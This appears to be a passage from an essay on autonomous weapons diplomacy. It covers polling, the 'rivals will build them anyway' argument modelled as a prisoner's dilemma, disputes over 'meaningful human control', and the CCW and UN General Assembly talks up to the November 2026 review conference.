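In August 2018 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users whether the United States should develop AI for warfare. Thirty percent said yes, 39 percent said no and 32 percent did not know. Brookings then asked what they would think if adversaries were already developing it. Support rose to 45 percent and opposition fell to 25 percent, while the undecided share hardly moved, so most of the new support seems to have come from opponents rather than the undecided. The question covered all AI for warfare, including logistics, and even if adversaries were developing it, fewer than half of respondents said yes.

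The rivalry argument is unusually effective at ending a conversation because the person making it doesn't have to defend the weapons. They can agree that a machine that hunts people is horrible, then add that China or Russia will build one anyway. A moral objection doesn't answer that claim, and to continue, the other person would need to know something about Chinese military policy, which few people do. The objector may also sound as if they would rather lose a war. In Witte's model of fear appeals, the argument leaves the threat as high as before and removes the belief that any response would work.

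Its core is sound, as a simple game can show. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build autonomous weapons. The invented numbers below show how one of them values the possible outcomes.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We build | 4 | 1 |

A country scores one point more by building, whatever its rival does. But if both build, each scores 1, when each could have scored 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who says "they will build them anyway" is right that holding back alone is a bad move, but the game also shows why both countries might want a treaty.

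The treaty has to make cheating unattractive. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and a cheat who is caught loses *F* points through sanctions and lost trust, then cheating on a rival who keeps the treaty brings an average of 4 − *pF* points. That is less than the 3 points for keeping it too whenever *pF* is more than 1. The penalty has to be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

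One in ten might be optimistic for autonomous weapons. The autonomy is mostly in the software, so a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an update could turn one into the other. A country could also sign a treaty and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. But inspectors would have a better chance of noticing a factory that made small armed drones by the hundred thousand. The rivalry argument is therefore weaker against a treaty on the swarms that could kill the most people than against one that tries to regulate every drone.

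The argument also assumes that a country must answer a weapon with the same weapon. An army that fears drone swarms mainly needs a way to shoot them down, and the leading proposals would allow defences against drones and missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, wants to ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. States accepted a similar kind of limit in 1995, when they added a protocol to the CCW banning lasers designed to blind people, although any of them could have argued that its rivals would build such lasers anyway.

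Russia fits well with the argument that America's rivals would build these weapons anyway, but China's position is less clear. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would leave it free to build them. In October 2026 it abstained when states voted on negotiations, and the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The United States voted against, and a Chinese official could cite that vote to argue that the other side would build the weapons anyway.

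Some people reject the argument on moral grounds. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told AP reporters that she could not see why competition with China should stop Americans from being "more humane about it", according to WHDH's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In the accompanying poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important, and far more said the same of keeping AI under human control. But most people in the CBS News poll also wanted to stay ahead of China. Many evidently want both, so the one they favor in a conversation may depend on which somebody mentions first.

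### "Meaningful human control"

When campaigners first asked for a ban, they ran into an argument about definitions. Governments could say that no fully autonomous weapon existed, or that a ban would outlaw the missile defences on their ships. In 2013, a small British disarmament group called Article 36 suggested that states instead start by agreeing that people must keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, and working out what that involved.

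The phrase "meaningful human control" shifted the discussion from machines to people, so diplomats could discuss how much an officer should know before launching a weapon without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy or admitting that their own army had any. It was also hard to oppose, since no government wants to argue for meaningless control or for none. The United States never adopted the phrase, preferring the Pentagon's 2012 wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the two were close enough for the Americans to keep taking part in the talks. By 2019 states had agreed on 11 guiding principles. One of them, which Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* quotes, is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

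But people can agree on the phrase and mean different things by it. An officer might launch a drone to spend six hours searching a hundred square kilometres for enemy radars and destroying any it finds. Some would say she was in control because she chose the area, the time and the type of target. Others would disagree because she didn't know which radar it would hit, or whether a school bus would be parked beside it. Kommersant explains human control as an operator's ability to intervene while the weapon is choosing and attacking. By that standard, she has control if she can call the drone back, even when she isn't watching it.

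At the other extreme, a person can approve every strike and still have very little control. This could happen if a few soldiers using Maven reached the goal of a thousand targeting decisions an hour. They would still comply with a treaty that required only a human decision. For anyone worried about AI targeting support, this is perhaps the most serious weakness of the phrase, and only the word "meaningful" addresses it.

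In September 2026, governments endorsed human control over weapons but removed much of its content. After three years of work, a group of government experts under the CCW agreed on a report setting out elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on deleting references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An officer would need a weapon to have these properties to control it in any useful sense, because she can't limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, American and Russian delegates spent some 15 hours on amendments and also removed a requirement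 for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike, which is the kind of check the school in Minab needed.

The same delegates cut a reference to ethical considerations, which was the most natural place in the text for an appeal to public conscience. They also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the laws of war, leaving out human rights law, which applies to police forces as well as armies. Campaigners can still make the legal argument because the Martens clause remains in the CCW's preamble, but they will find little in the experts' report to help them.

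The ICRC tried to be more definite with its two categories. Lawyers could argue for years about whether control was meaningful, but they could often tell from a weapon's design and orders whether it was meant to attack people. Even that test has difficulties, since a weapon that targets vehicles will usually kill whoever is inside.

### From a report to a mandate

States began discussing the weapons in Geneva in May 2014, 18 months after Human Rights Watch's first report on them, which is fast for disarmament. The talks moved much more slowly over the next 12 years. States set up the group of experts in 2016. Under its latest mandate, the group met for ten days a year and had to adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2025).

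At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to open negotiations on a treaty. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for stopping the negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal got little support. The conference settled on ten more days of talks in 2022, if funding was available.

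Campaigners then put more of their effort into the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold its own talks on the weapons. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The talks took place the following May, and 96 countries attended. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) puts the number of countries that support negotiating a treaty at more than 120.

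In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on rules. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* lists the United States and Israel as opponents, alongside the three earlier ones. This resolution asked for more than the one in 2024, so the slightly lower total does not mean that support had fallen. But fewer than 163 governments would push for a strong treaty, since a vote in the Assembly binds nobody. In September, only 76 states had said they supported moving to negotiations on the basis of the experts' work. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a narrow majority of its 128.

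The review conference that opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026 was the campaign's best chance so far. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed agreeing on a treaty within a year. The United States had suggested spending five years on a non-binding document. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that timetable and pointed out that states have negotiated whole treaties in 15 months.

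Russia began by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which kept the conference from adopting an agenda. Six hours later, the conference president was still trying to resolve the dispute. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that campaigners thought Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) describes Russia using the same tactic at a meeting two years earlier, when it would confirm the rules of procedure only if other states restricted the observers. Such restrictions are a fairly direct obstacle to a campaign that claims to bring the public's conscience into the talks.

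The delegates finished at about five in the morning on November 21. Some of them had objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text asks states to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The group of experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews, though Guterres had wanted one by the end of the year. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots, which complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the lawyer Beatrice Fihn, who described the decision as "pushing the can down the road".

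Nakamitsu has a point, because in 2021 the same conference could not agree to work on an instrument of any kind. The campaign helped turn a subject that disarmament groups once avoided as science fiction into one that 128 governments discussed through the night. The war in Ukraine also did a great deal to convince governments that the weapons were real. But after 14 years there is still no binding rule specifically for autonomous weapons, and the weapons have gone from prototypes to reported use.

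### What public discussion could have changed

The CCW has not produced a new restriction on any weapon for about 30 years, in large part because of its consensus rule. If each of its 128 parties had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28 percent. Real governments do not decide independently, and those that refuse usually have an army that wants the weapon, but one refusal can still block a proposal that the other 127 parties accept.

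Russia was the lone holdout in 2026. Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) quotes an unnamed diplomat who said on the last day that only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations. Ipsos had found that a majority of Russians opposed autonomous weapons, but a government that punishes people for criticising its war in Ukraine is unlikely to change course because its citizens object to these weapons. Conversations among people in the United States or Germany would not have changed Russia's position either.

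Russia may not really have been alone in its opposition. When one country is certain to block a proposal, others that dislike it can stay quiet and let that country take the blame. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which retells a report in *The Guardian*, lists several makers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement, among them Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also describes European and NATO countries as open to a new protocol, so some of these governments may not have settled on a position. The American delegation, according to the diplomats, worked for a text that everyone could accept, but it did not want a binding treaty either. If Russia had given way, the United States would have had to say yes or no in public.

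These are mostly democracies, where public discussion should have had some effect, but there is little sign that it did. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, about three quarters of respondents in Turkey and South Korea opposed autonomous weapons, among the highest shares in the 26 countries surveyed, yet both governments argued against a binding law eight years later. The United States did not vote against the December 2024 resolution but voted against the October 2026 one. American opinion had not become more favorable to the weapons in between, but the president had changed. Governments can probably ignore a majority like this without consequence because people who tell pollsters they object vote on other issues and seldom bring the subject up.

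More discussion could have a greater effect outside the CCW. Supporters of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions gave up on consensus and negotiated among willing states, and Human Rights Watch has suggested the same route for autonomous weapons since 2021. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out of the resulting treaty, which is a serious drawback because they are among the countries most likely to use the weapons. The treaty might still influence them, as the landmine treaty seems to have influenced some countries that never joined. Ministers in Germany or South Korea would also have to decide whether to sign, and explain their decision to voters who mostly dislike these weapons. They have not had to do this while Russia was blocking the CCW talks.
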